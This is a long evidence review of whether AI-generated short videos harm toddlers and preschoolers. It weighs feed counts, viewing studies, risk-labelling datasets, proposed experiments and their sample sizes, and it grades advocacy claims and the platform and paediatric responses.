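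The other counts come from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing software. *AI Slop Report* classified the first 500 Shorts shown to a new YouTube account. *The TikTok AI Slop Report* did the same with a new TikTok account and also reviewed 2,000 featured videos under popular tags for children.

| Sample | Date | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, one session after a CoComelon video | Not given | Over 40% |
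| YouTube, first 500 Shorts on one new account | October 2025 | 21% |
| TikTok, first 500 videos on one new account | May 2026 | 59% |
| TikTok, 2,000 featured videos under children's tags | May 2026 | 57% |

Neither of Kapwing's new accounts imitated a child's, so the two feeds show what a new user of any age might get. The children's tags are more relevant, but the share ranged from 97 of 100 videos under #cartoonkids to about one in ten under #babytok, so the 57% total depends on which tags Kapwing chose. A tag also shows whom the uploader wanted to reach, not who watched.

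Kapwing's reports are about slop, but its staff counted any video with obvious AI visuals, so they would include a carefully made AI-generated cartoon and miss a generated one that looked human-made. Kapwing also sells video software and gains publicity from striking numbers. Still, its staff classified more than 10,000 TikTok videos in the same way, and children's videos had by far the largest generated share of the 20 categories, followed by science and education at 35%. It is safe to conclude that generated videos are common in short-video feeds and especially common among those aimed at children, but no count measures what share of young children's viewing time they take up.

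### What toddlers watched before the surge

The best evidence on what toddlers watch comes from the group of Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan. Woods, McClure and colleagues (2026), in *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers*, recruited 361 families with a two-year-old and found that 71.5% of the children watched YouTube or YouTube Kids. For regular viewers of the main site, the researchers collected links to the last ten videos the child had seen, which gave them 1,032 different videos from 158 children.

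The researchers did not record whether a video was AI-generated, but the dates suggest that few were. They collected the viewing histories between 2022 and 2024, and about three quarters of the videos had been on YouTube since before April 2023, when few people had tools for generating video. The results therefore give a fair picture of human-made YouTube. The videos were also much longer than generated clips. Their median length was 12 minutes, and at least three quarters ran for three and a half minutes or more. A toddler who watches mainly long videos will see fewer generated clips than the counts of Shorts suggest.

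Nine trained coders then rated the videos:

| Feature | Share of videos |
|---|---|
| Distracting effects, such as flashes, sparkles and added giggles | 39% |
| Pleasures for the child to enjoy by watching, such as toys, sweets and messes | 49% |
| Branded products | 16% |
| Strong examples of good behaviour | 15% |
| Simple educational content, such as reciting colours | 33% |
| Educational content taught in a way that suits toddlers | 17% |

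Coders gave a video the top educational level only if they found a learning goal and methods such as repetition, questions with pauses, or links to the child's own life. Half of the videos had no educational content. The coders agreed well on the other ratings but could not agree on fast pace, so the researchers dropped their plan to rate it. Quick judgments that a video is "too fast" may therefore be unreliable.

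Other studies have found similar results. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Can YouTube help kids learn?* (2024) cites one that found that only 1 in 20 of the videos children watched online had high educational value. It also describes a report by the research institute SRI, which found that educational YouTube videos for children of about four to six used characters and plot less than educational television does. An earlier study led by Radesky found that one in four YouTube videos watched by children up to age eight was meant for an older audience, according to Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids’ YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads*. The difference between the shares of good educational videos, 5% and 17%, doesn't show that YouTube improved, because the studies covered different ages and probably set different standards. But by either figure the average video is poor, so it is the right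 comparison for a generated clip, and *Sesame Street* is an unusually demanding one.

Woods and colleagues also tested the toddlers' executive function, for example by asking them to wait for a snack. Children who watched lower-quality videos did no worse on these tests. The sample was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.2 but could have missed a smaller one. Many toddlers could not finish the tests, and the study took place at one point in time. The results don't support the idea that low-quality video weakens self-control at this age, but they can't rule out a small or delayed effect.

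At the Brookings webinar, Radesky said that her lab had begun to find nonsensical generated clips among the links that parents sent in, but she gave no count. She described the hatching horse clip in terms similar to her lab's codes, pointing out the surprise egg, rainbows and sparkles, all of which also occur in human-made videos. She thought it highly likely that children from poorer families see more generated video, though her lab had not yet analysed this. The lab could test whether generated clips are worse than human-made ones by rating equal numbers of each, matched for length, on the same scale. This would not require showing any clips to children.

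### Ratings of risk

The most detailed study of the content of generated videos is *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Shandong University in China. The team built CAVSR, a collection of 605 videos from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote, to test software that screens videos for risks to children aged about three to six.

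Four researchers searched by hand for videos that had both an AI label or tag and a tag such as "children" or "early education". They started with 650 and removed 5 duplicates, 12 videos that weren't AI-generated and 8 that were damaged or unclear. That would leave 625, and the paper does not explain a remaining discrepancy of 20 videos. The search missed unlabelled generated videos, which may be the ones parents are least likely to recognise as AI-generated.

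Three experts in child education looked at sample videos and, through group discussions, drew up a list of 26 risk labels in 6 broad categories. Three trained annotators then labelled every video independently and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The most common labels included distorted bodies, wrong ideas about the body, dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety cues and confusing logic. Discrimination and online security risks were rare.

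The common labels match what the New York Times reporters saw, so the collection is useful evidence about the kinds of errors in generated videos. But the shares can't be applied to all generated children's videos, because the researchers picked the sample by hand. They also labelled no human-made videos, so it's unclear whether generated ones are riskier. Woods and colleagues published a measure of agreement for their coders, but these researchers didn't report how often the annotators agreed before their discussions, so the annotators may have disagreed a great deal at first.

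More importantly, a label records what an adult thinks a video might do to a child. The label "wrong ideas about the body" means that an adult expects children to learn something false from seeing a distorted body, but nobody tested this with children. One video in the collection shows a cartoon-like cat with two heads. Nickelodeon, a children's channel, ran *CatDog*, a cartoon about an animal with a head at each end, for several years, presumably without convincing viewers that such animals exist. In the experiment with *SpongeBob* clips, most four-year-olds rejected impossible cartoon events. Other labels are more plausible, because there is good evidence that young children copy what they see on video.

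The rest of the study compares software with the experts. The best program, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.75 on the 6 categories and 0.50 on the 26 labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers' own program scored slightly lower and once mistook a cartoon pig's stiff movements for a risk. These scores measure only how well software reproduces the judgement of three adults.

To measure an effect on children rather than only label the videos, researchers could show some children clips with distorted bodies and others the same clips with normal bodies, then ask both groups how many legs a horse has.

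### Experiments with children

A search of PubMed, arXiv and the open web in early December 2026, using several wordings, found no experiment that showed incoherent generated video to children under six. It also found none that compared what children this age learned or believed after watching generated versus human-made video. The search was not exhaustive, and unfinished or unpublished studies may exist.

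The closest experiment is *A novel approach to exploring infant gaze patterns with AI-manipulated videos* (Viktorsson, Lundman and Astor, 2025), from Uppsala University in Sweden. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could adapt test videos for different countries without refilming. They used AI to change the appearance of women singing nursery rhymes in two videos. One program redrew the whole video and gave the women different hair and eye colours, and the other swapped their faces. The sound and movements stayed the same. Infants aged 12 to 14 months watched the original and altered versions while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked.

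The infants looked at the screen for more than nine of the ten seconds analysed, whichever version they saw. The researchers also measured how much each infant looked at the eyes compared with the mouth, which varies a lot between infants. Of the time spent looking at either, the 46 infants in the analysis spent 54% on the eyes in the originals and 60% in the redrawn videos. The 31 infants who also saw face-swapped videos spent 52% on the eyes in those. Infants who looked more at the eyes in one version strongly tended to do so in the others (correlations of 0.87).

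The shift from 54% to 60% is less certain, but it is probably real, though small (*d* of about 0.2). In the main test, the shift could have been due to chance, but a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two explanations fit the data, favoured a difference. The published averages and correlations suggest that comparing each infant with itself would also show one.

In another part of the study, infants watched AI-altered videos of a person turning to look at one of two toys. They tended to look at the toy the person had turned to, as infants do with ordinary videos.

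This study is the best direct evidence that AI-made pictures are not in themselves strange to a one-year-old. But a person sang and moved in every clip, and the AI changed only how she looked. The videos were coherent, and the researchers did not test learning. An infant who watches nearly all of one ten-second clip can't watch another for much longer, so the study can't show whether generated video holds attention better.

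Three other studies with young children used AI in different ways:

- Chen (2025), in *Enjoyment of AI-generated stories blending art and science*, had 120 Chinese children aged five and six listen to a story about protecting the environment that ChatGPT had written. Those who enjoyed it more behaved in a more environmentally friendly way in a task two weeks later. No group heard a human-written story, or none, so the result may apply to any story or simply to children who like nature.
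- Tsang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *AnimAlte*, tried out a program with five families whose children were three to five. The children watched the human-made cartoon *Peppa Pig*, and the software answered questions about it and generated lifelike pictures of things in the episode. The parents liked it, but the researchers did not test what the children learned.
- Guo and Gao (2026), in *Generative AI-Assisted Preschool Instruction and Children’s Creative Learning Engagement*, surveyed 486 preschool teachers. Passive teaching that depended on AI went with less engaged children, but these were the teachers' own reports from a single survey.

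In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) asked 37 children aged six to ten whether a person or a "SmartBot" had made each of a series of texts and pictures. The children were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, while adults were right 59% of the time. Younger children would hardly do better, so it seems unlikely that a toddler reacts to knowing that a video is AI-generated. By contrast, *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes*, an eye-tracking study of 40 adults, found that where viewers looked depended more on whether they believed a video was AI-made than on whether it was. If generated video affects toddlers, the cause must be something in the pictures or sound, and an experiment with young children would have to measure the effects of those.

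*Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) suggests a way to test the prediction that children who grow up with generated video will be worse at spotting fakes. In its experiment with 100 participants, one group watched AI videos and the other watched human-made ones, then both watched human-made videos. Realistic AI videos made people less confident in the human-made ones that followed. Researchers could use the same order with five-year-olds and ask after each human-made video whether what it showed could happen.

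### Separating AI from incoherence

Showing some children typical generated clips and others *Sesame Street* would not reveal why the results differed. The generated clips would be AI-made, less coherent, shorter and probably worse written, all at once. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of incoherence, researchers need four groups:

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | An animator's cartoon in which a farmer feeds a horse and the horse trots off | The same animator's version, with unrelated scenes and a voice that names the wrong animals |
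| Generated | An AI version of the coherent cartoon | An AI version of the incoherent cartoon |

All four videos would be the same length, and the coherent and incoherent versions would differ only in coherence. The incoherent versions should contain no impossible events, because such events may affect self-control even when a story makes sense. An extra leg that appears mid-shot is both an error and an impossible event, so it would need a separate comparison. Researchers would also need several stories for each group, to avoid the problem of comparing single cartoons such as *SpongeBob* and *Caillou*.

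If both incoherent versions led to worse results, incoherence would be the cause, and AI would matter only because it makes incoherent videos cheap and plentiful. If both generated versions led to worse results, the cause would be something in AI pictures or voices. There could also be what statisticians call an interaction, where incoherence does more harm in generated video than in human-made video, perhaps because AI makes mistakes that a person would not think to draw.

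The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, such as the number of words learned. They should test the children before and after watching, and again a week later. The testers should not know which video a child saw.

### How many children it would take

A study with too few children can miss a real effect. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a comparison of two groups, the number of children needed in each is:

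*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many children.

| Effect size (*d*) | Children per group, two groups | Total, two groups | Total to detect an interaction of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | About 500 |
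| 0.3 | 174 | 348 | About 1,400 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 | About 3,140 |

The four-group design can test the effect of AI and the effect of incoherence together, because every child counts towards both comparisons. With 126 children and an effect of 0.5, each group would have about 32.

Measuring the interaction takes more children because it is a difference between two differences: how much worse incoherent video is when AI makes it, minus how much worse it is when a person does. If researchers divide the same number of children among four groups instead of two, each group is half as large, so the variance (random variation) of its average doubles. The calculation also combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance again. It then takes four times as many children to bring the variance back down.

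These numbers are far larger than those in most experiments on young children and video. With 20 children per group, as in the *SpongeBob* experiment, a study has 80% power only for effects of about 0.9 or larger. The effects that seem plausible here are much smaller. The closest comparison is probably the *Looney Tunes* experiment, where impossible events had an effect of 0.2 on toddlers.

A study would need fewer children if each child watched both kinds of video, about a week apart, because each child would serve as their own comparison. If a child's two scores correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.3 takes about 87 children in total instead of 348. This design works well for measuring attention and self-control. For learning, the two videos would have to teach different words, since a child can't unlearn the first set. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 would probably still take more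 children than a single laboratory could test, but several laboratories could share the work or test children at home over video chat.

### Whether it would be ethical

Toddlers cannot consent, and they would gain nothing from watching the clips. In the United States, ethics boards can approve such research with a parent's permission if the risk is no greater than in everyday life. Watching a few minutes of odd cartoons probably meets that standard, since most two-year-olds in the Michigan study already watched YouTube. The Swedish researchers obtained ethical approval and the written consent of every infant's caregiver.

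The main objection to such experiments is that researchers would be showing toddlers something many experts consider harmful. Lajka reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents to avoid AI-generated content for young children. But that advice is about what children watch at home, often for long periods, and the experiment would last minutes. Researchers should still exclude some clips. Videos of babies eating whole grapes or children riding without seat belts could lead to an injury after one viewing, and frightening ones could upset a child. Parents should see the clips beforehand, and researchers should stop the session if the child turns away or becomes distressed. Afterwards, an adult could correct anything false in the clips.

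A direct test of lasting harm would require showing toddlers such clips every day for months, which would be harder to justify. Researchers could instead recruit families whose children already watch generated videos and help a randomly chosen half remove these videos from their children's viewing. No child would see more than before, and any benefit would be evidence that the videos had been doing harm. Parents would need a practical way to filter the videos. At the Brookings webinar, Radesky called for a switch that turns off AI-generated content. Until platforms provide one, researchers could give one group playlists of checked videos and the comparison group similar playlists that still include generated clips.

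## The claims of harm, one by one

Statements that generated videos damage young children usually pack several steps of reasoning into one sentence. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Exposure: young children see many generated clips.
2. Features: the clips have properties that could matter to a child, such as impossible events or the lack of a story.
3. Effect: those properties change what children know, believe or do.
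4. Persistence: the change lasts, or small changes add up over months.
5. Comparison: the children end up worse off than if they had watched or done whatever they would have otherwise.

A claim of damaged development needs all five premises, and each adds a chance of being wrong. For example, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33% (0.8⁵). A person can therefore find each premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. Some claims need fewer premises. A toddler who copies a cartoon baby eating whole grapes could choke after one clip, so that claim doesn't depend on persistence.

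The premises about exposure and features have the best evidence. Counts of short-video feeds turned up many AI-generated clips, and reviewers found warped bodies, garbled text and missing stories in them. Most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

### The Fairplay letter

The fullest statement of the case is Fairplay's open letter *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026), which the campaign group sent on 1 April to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and Neal Mohan, the head of YouTube. Rachel Franz of Fairplay told the Brookings webinar that 230 experts and organisations had signed. The signatories include the paediatricians Jenny Radesky and Tiffany Munzer, and the psychologist Kathy Hirsh-Pasek, one of the researchers who taught toddlers verbs over video chat. Several signatories know the research on children's media very well, so their shared worry deserves attention, but it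 is a prediction rather than a research finding.

Fairplay wants YouTube to label all generated content, keep it off YouTube Kids and out of videos marked "Made for Kids", and stop recommending it to anyone under 18. It also wants a switch that lets parents turn such content off, and it wants Google to stop investing in generated children's videos.

The letter begins by stating as fact that AI slop harms children's development. Fairplay later concedes that "there is much we don't know" about the consequences, but soon adds that the videos "are already having profound impacts on children right now". A few months earlier, the Express Tribune's *Health experts warn YouTube AI content for babies may distort developing sense* (2025) had reported a more cautious warning that such videos "may" disrupt how children learn what is real. No experiment with young children seems to have been published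 in between.

Fairplay links to a good deal of research, but the studies of AI content tested adults, and the studies of children's screen use did not cover generated video.

### Reality and fakes

Fairplay argues that young children believe what they see, and that repeated exposure makes people more likely to accept AI images as real. It also says AI exposure affects children's understanding of reality "exponentially", but cites no measurement of such growth.

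The claim that the clips distort children's sense of reality is more plausible for lifelike clips than for cartoons. Most four-year-olds rejected impossible events in a cartoon, so a cartoon horse that hatches from an egg is unlikely to mislead them. But they accepted nearly half of the impossible events that real actors performed, so a lifelike animal doing something absurd is a more reasonable worry, mainly between the ages of three and five.

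McCall Booth, a developmental psychologist who also signed the letter, told the *New York Times* that children who see a lot of AI slop "may have a harder time in the future identifying fake content", because they will have got used to improbable but realistic-looking characters. For this to happen, a toddler would have to carry a loose expectation from the age of two to an age when judging videos matters. Convincing generated video has not existed long enough for anyone to follow children that far.

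Fairplay's letter also cites research in which adults identified AI content about half the time and linguistics experts were wrong 62% of the time. These people grew up without generated video. If they can do no better than guess, early exposure could hardly make children much worse at spotting it by eye. It might still weaken their ability to judge from general knowledge that a scene is too unlikely to be true. Or it might make them doubt too much, since people in the experiment who watched realistic AI videos first became less confident in the human-made ones that followed.

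### Overload and hijacked attention

Fairplay says that children's brains try to find meaning in nonsensical content and become overloaded. It appears to support this claim with a link to a newspaper article, not a study. The closest research is on fantastical cartoons. Preschoolers did somewhat worse on tests of self-control after watching them, though not in every experiment.

However, that research is about impossible events rather than nonsense. Five-year-olds were less absorbed in *Sesame Street* when its speech made no sense, and a child who has stopped trying to follow a video is probably not overloaded by it. The overload claim therefore fits a clip with a clear but impossible event, such as the hatching horse, better than a clip that makes no sense.

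Fairplay also treats the videos' bizarre, plotless content as evidence that their makers want to hijack children's attention. It may be good evidence of motive, although makers also leave out plots because they take time to write. It doesn't show that such content holds children's attention better. In the experiments, no age group looked reliably longer at scrambled television than at the original, and toddlers looked away from the scrambled version sooner.

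Radesky gave a better argument at the Brookings webinar. She said young children have weak control over their attention and are drawn to flashy, new things. She also described infants in her clinic, who look straight at a new object, take it in and then move on to something else. A feed that supplied another new object just as the child would have turned away could lengthen the session, even if no single clip were gripping.

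Nobody outside Google can easily test this, but Google has records of how long videos play on YouTube Kids. It could compare the length of sessions that have many generated clips with the length of sessions that have few, though the records wouldn't show whether a child was looking at the screen.

### Displaced time, and the long-term studies

The displacement claim is that videos take time from the play, sleep and company that children need. Fairplay makes this claim about YouTube content in general, "AI or not", and the evidence isn't specific to AI-generated video either. As with the claim about talk, generated video makes the problem worse only if it leads children to watch for longer, and nobody has tested whether it does.

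Fairplay links to three studies to show that more screen time goes with other problems. The one on tantrums covered 422 children aged three to five, and Michigan Medicine describes its message for parents in *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*. The researchers asked how often parents used a phone or tablet to calm an upset child. Children whose parents did this more often were more emotionally reactive in the following months, and more reactive children were also more likely to get a device later, so the influence may run both ways. The link was specific to boys and to energetic, impulsive children, according to *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years*, a review of research on this age group. The study measured the use of devices for soothing, so it did not test Fairplay's claim that total screen time leads to tantrums.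 The analysis also did not consider what was on the screen.

For sensory problems, Fairplay cites Heffler and colleagues (2024), *Early-Life Digital Media Experiences and Development of Atypical Sensory Processing*. They used data on 1,471 American children who joined a national study between 2011 and 2014. Parents reported whether their child watched television or videos at 12 months, and for how many hours a day at 18 and 24 months. When the children were about 33 months old, the parents answered questions about how the children reacted to sensations such as sound and touch. Children who had watched at 12 months had about twice the odds of scoring high on "low registration", which means missing or responding slowly to what they see, hear or feel (odds ratio 2.05, confidence interval 1.31 to 3.20). According to Drexel University, the study covered only television and DVDs, not phones or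 tablets.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, raised three objections. Children with sensory difficulties may seek out screens. Something else, such as a noisy home, may lead to both the difficulties and the screen use. Heffler and colleagues also did not correct for making many comparisons, so some of their findings could be due to chance.

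The last objection is the weakest. The study allows 24 comparisons, covering high and low groups for four kinds of behaviour at three ages. Chance alone would make about one look reliable, but Heffler and colleagues list nine in their summary. The other two objections still hold. The finding also gives little support for a general claim, because a later paper, *Screen habits and effects on sensory profiles in 6- to 36-month-old toddlers*, describes the study as the only earlier one to link toddlers' sensory profiles with their own screen time.

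The link for sedentary behaviour leads to Zablotsky, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Screen Time Use and Health Outcomes Among US Teenagers*. They surveyed 1,952 Americans aged 12 to 17. Of those with at least four hours of screen time a day, 45.6% were seldom physically active, compared with 32.1% of the rest. The survey did not cover what the teenagers watched. It was also done only once, so it can't show whether screen time made teenagers less active or inactive teenagers had more time for screens. The study is weak evidence about two-year-olds because its youngest participants were 12.

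Long-term studies of younger children give mixed results. *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* covers one in which children who started using screens later, and whose parents talked with them during viewing, had better cognitive development at ages two to four. In another, children who used several media at once at 18 months had weaker cognitive skills at four and more behavioural problems at four and six. A third found no link between screen time during pandemic lockdowns and later behavioural problems.

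The most prominent recent summary is the US advisory *Surgeon General's Warning on the Harms of Screen Use* (2026). It links early screen exposure with poorer language and difficulties with attention and behaviour, and screen use before bedtime with shorter and worse sleep. It also cites emerging evidence that cutting young children's screen time may improve their sleep and development, especially when parents take part. That evidence is more useful than a correlation because it comes from changing what families did. However, the advisory is not a systematic review, which would set rules in advance for finding and choosing studies, and it acknowledges that most of the available evidence is observational.

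None of this research can distinguish one kind of video from another. Kwon, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Sectional Associations of Screen Media Use Patterns with Executive Functioning* that most studies of screen time and self-control measure only total screen time. Their survey of 238 mothers of three- and four-year-olds separates videos from games and phones from televisions, but it would still put an AI-generated clip and an episode of *Bluey* in the same category.

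For language, the correlation with screen time is small, and the randomised trials of baby videos found neither a gain nor a loss.

### Violent fruit and "cognitive decline"

In August 2026 a stronger claim spread, that AI slop causes cognitive decline and violent tendencies in children. It goes back to Pugnana's *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (2026), a short analysis on the website of the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), dated 10 August. Pugnana and two colleagues work at ITSTIME, an Italian centre that studies terrorism and security. While monitoring TikTok, they found AI-generated videos in which cartoon fruit and vegetables mutilate and kill each other. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw. In another, a "Carrot Khalifah" tells his army that "the Carrot State will rise again", echoing an Islamic State slogan.

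The analysis shows that such videos exist, and that some borrow from extremist propaganda. Pugnana and colleagues don't report how many videos they watched or how they chose them. They tested no children, and give no viewer ages beyond references to minors and young people. They hedge some of their conclusions, writing that the videos "may make violence seem funny, normal or even exciting to emulate", but state as fact that such content normalises violent narratives and that the clips act as "attention traps". The Next Web's *An analysis links violent AI 'slop' to 'brain rot'*, a useful critique of the coverage, is therefore wrong to credit them with writing in the conditional throughout.

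The claim then grew as others repeated it:

- On the same day, an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, OECD's *AI-Generated Violent Fruit and Vegetable Videos on TikTok Linked to Youth Radicalization* (2026), classed the videos as an AI use that "directly leads to harm". AI wrote the entry's summary, and the site warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view.
- Sky News' *Violent AI clips of fruit and veg characters* (2026) kept the hedge, reporting that the clips "could help radicalise young people".
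- On 17 August came Euronews' *AI 'slop' could cause cognitive decline and violent tendencies among kids* (2026), which attributed the claim to a "study". The headline has "could", but the article's web address still has "causes".
- In German, Euronews told readers that AI slop weakens children's mental development and promotes a tendency to violence. In Arabic, Euronews wrote that it causes mental decline and violent tendencies. The French and Italian versions kept a "could".

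The largest jump was from "brain rot" to "cognitive decline". Pugnana and colleagues use "brain rot" as internet users do, for the psychological and cultural effects of constantly consuming fast, fragmented media, and never mention cognitive decline. Euronews' article treats the two as the same thing, although, as The Next Web notes, nobody measured cognition. Cognitive decline normally means losing abilities one already had, so detecting it requires testing the same people at least twice. In small children, whose abilities are still growing, researchers would look for slower growth.

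The Surgeon General cites a link between heavier digital media use in preschoolers and a thinner cortex, the brain's outer layer, in areas that support vision and higher-level thinking. But the cortex also thins as healthy children mature, so a thinner one isn't necessarily worse. The finding is also only a correlation, and it isn't about AI-generated video.

The claim about violence has slightly more evidence behind it. In the Canadian cohort that researchers followed from age four, children who saw more violent content early on had more antisocial behaviour later. That is reason enough to keep the video of the carrot with a saw away from preschoolers, whether a person or AI made it. The finding doesn't support a claim about radicalisation, and it isn't clear how many preschoolers see these videos. The viewer mentioned at the Brookings webinar was the moderator's 18-year-old, who found them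 funny.

### The claims graded

The table gives each claim one of five grades. "Supported for generated video" means the evidence comes from examining the clips themselves. "Supported for video or screen time in general" means the evidence comes from other screens, and often consists of associations that may not be causal. "Plausible by analogy" means experiments on something similar suggest the claim may be true. "Untested" means no study is similar enough to judge the claim by, and "in tension with evidence" means the most similar studies suggest the opposite. The second column shows each claim's most doubtful premise.

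| Claim | Premise in most doubt | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated clips are common in short-video feeds, especially those aimed at children | Exposure | Supported for generated video | Counts on YouTube and TikTok, though not of children's own viewing time |
| Many clips have warped bodies, garbled text or no story | Features | Supported for generated video | Two separate reviews of clips |
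| Toddlers learn little from the clips | Effect | Supported for video in general | The video deficit and the baby-video trials |
| Viewing takes time from talk, sleep and active play | Comparison | Supported for screen time in general | Mostly associations, and no sign that generated video takes more time |
| Viewing delays language | Comparison | Supported for screen time in general | A small association, which the randomised trials did not confirm |
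| Viewing goes with tantrums and sensory problems | Effect | Supported for screen use in general | Associations only, from one main study each |
| Children copy dangerous acts | Effect | Plausible by analogy | Infants copy harmless actions from film |
| Preschoolers pick up wrong words, letters or facts | Effect | Plausible by analogy | They learn correct ones from television |
| Preschoolers think lifelike impossible scenes could happen | Effect | Plausible by analogy | Four-year-olds accepted nearly half of such scenes with real actors |
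| A run of impossible events weakens self-control for a short time | Effect | Plausible by analogy | Fantastical cartoons did so in several experiments, but not in all |
| Children will be worse at spotting fakes later | Persistence | Untested | Nobody has followed children for long enough |
| The clips do lasting damage to attention or self-control | Persistence | Untested | One long-term study of ordinary television found no reliable link with fantasy or pace |
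| Feeds of generated clips lengthen viewing | Effect | Untested | No published comparison of sessions |
| The clips cause cognitive decline | Effect | Untested | The source of the claim tested no children |
| The clips make young children violent or extremist | Effect | Untested | Violent content in general goes with later antisocial behaviour |
| The clips are worse than the human-made videos they replace | Comparison | Untested | Nobody has rated both on one scale |
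| Preschoolers think impossible cartoon scenes could happen | Effect | In tension with evidence | Most four-year-olds rejected them |
| Nonsense overloads children's minds | Effect | In tension with evidence | Speech that made no sense absorbed five-year-olds less |
| Nonsense holds attention better than a story | Effect | In tension with evidence | Children looked away from scrambled programmes sooner, or watched them no longer |

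### The case for acting without proof

Missing evidence of harm is evidence of safety only if researchers have looked for harm and not found it. With generated clips they have hardly looked. A parent or a regulator therefore has to decide without knowing, and the sensible choice depends on what each option costs. Limiting the clips is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *B*

where *p* is the chance that the clips leave a child worse off than what would replace them, *H* is how bad that would be, and *B* is what the family gives up.

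For a one-year-old, *B* is close to zero on the child's side. Children that age learn few or no words even from videos made to teach them, so a nonsensical clip offers them little. A small chance of a moderate harm is then enough to outweigh *B*, especially for a platform whose decision affects millions of children. This precautionary argument is much stronger than Fairplay's claim to know that harm is already happening. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, makes a general version of it in his letter introducing the Surgeon General's advisory, writing that "action cannot wait until all evidence is available".

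Parents also rely on screen time. Sweta Shah, who moderated the Brookings webinar, said it often gives them 20 minutes to make dinner. An episode of *Daniel Tiger* gives them the same 20 minutes, so the precautionary argument is very strong for replacing the clips with something better and weaker for turning off the screen, which is harder on the parent. Radesky made a similar point about families without childcare, for whom YouTube often fills a gap. She advises them to concentrate on high-quality content and gradually reduce the time.

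The argument applies equally to bad human-made videos, so anyone who uses it only against AI needs a further reason, such as the number of clips. It also doesn't show that a possible harm actually occurs. Exaggerated warnings do harm too. EdSurge's *New AAP 'Screen Time' Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (2026) reports that guilt about screen time has snowballed among parents in recent years, and a parent who has read that cartoons cause cognitive decline may worry about the wrong things.

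### What paediatricians advise

In January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional body of US paediatricians, published a new policy statement, *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents* (Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and colleagues). According to EdSurge, one of the biggest changes from the AAP's 2016 advice is that the new statement sets no fixed limit on screen time. The AAP mainly criticises the platforms, arguing in its announcement that most of them aim to increase engagement and profit, not to support children's health and development (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2026).

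The Academy's advice to families is mostly about the quality of media and who children use it with. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) summarises it as saying that good, age-appropriate media may support learning when a caregiver joins in, while designs that prolong use can displace sleep, exercise and time with people. Gallagher (2026), in *AAP Guidance on Kids and Today's Digital Ecosystem*, lists "screen out low-quality content" among its recommendations. The Academy's advice to avoid AI-generated content for young children differs because it is based on how the content was made, not on its quality.

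The Surgeon General's advisory does suggest time limits, with no screen time for children under 18 months, less than one hour a day for those under six, and two hours a day from six to 18. The two bodies have the same uncertain evidence. A time limit is easy to understand and check, but it counts an hour of *Sesame Street* the same as an hour of diving giraffes. Advice about quality fits the experimental findings better, but parents must then judge every video, which is hard when a new one starts every half minute.

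### YouTube's approach

YouTube allows AI-generated videos for children. As Fairplay explains, YouTube's disclosure rule exempts most of the videos at issue, such as a clip of animals diving into pools or a cartoon of children cleaning their teeth with toothbrushes made of teeth. On the main site, viewers have to open a video's description and scroll to find the label. YouTube Kids had no such label when Fairplay wrote its letter.

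At the webinar, Radesky recommended that parents hide Shorts and use YouTube Kids or a supervised account, where they can block channels more easily. Franz said that videos marked "Made for Kids" earn less, because US privacy law prevents YouTube from using children's data for personalised advertising. This weakens the incentive to make slop for children, although very cheap videos can still be profitable at low ad rates. Franz also said that, as of July 2026, no setting turned off AI-generated content, even on YouTube Kids.

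Google has also said it might stop paying for AI slop. In April, Fairplay complained that Google was still paying hundreds of channels that show nothing else, and that it was investing in Animaj, a studio that uses AI to make videos for young children. The investment suggests that Google does not consider AI-generated children's video harmful in itself, a position that is defensible on the evidence so far. Recommending these videos to toddlers without checking them is harder to defend.

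### Whether to ban videos by origin

The strongest objection to singling out generated video is that it mostly replaces poor human-made video. Half of the videos in Radesky's study of toddlers had no educational content, and nearly all of them predate the surge in generated video. Fairplay supports its case with a figure that only about 5% of YouTube videos labelled educational contain high-quality educational content, but that figure comes from a 2020 report, so it describes videos that people made. Disturbing videos for children also existed years before tools that generate cartoons from text. During a 2017 scandal known as "Elsagate", Google deleted 150,000 videos and suspended 270 accounts.

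A ban on all AI-generated content would also remove good material. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, argued at the webinar that the important difference is whether people design a programme around child development, not whether they use AI. He would like producers to use it to make versions in dozens of languages, to serve children with disabilities, and to try out ideas quickly. Fairplay's definition of AI-generated content covers visuals, audio and narratives, so its demands, read strictly, could require YouTube Kids to remove a carefully made programme because the Spanish version uses a synthetic voice.

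There is still a practical case for the ban, because judging quality is slow. Radesky's team needed nine trained coders, while a single channel can post about 50 videos a day. Whether a video is AI-generated is a crude test of its quality, but a platform could apply that test to every upload. If nearly all AI-generated children's videos are now poor, as the reviews suggest, children would lose little from the ban at first. They would lose more as careful producers adopted the tools.

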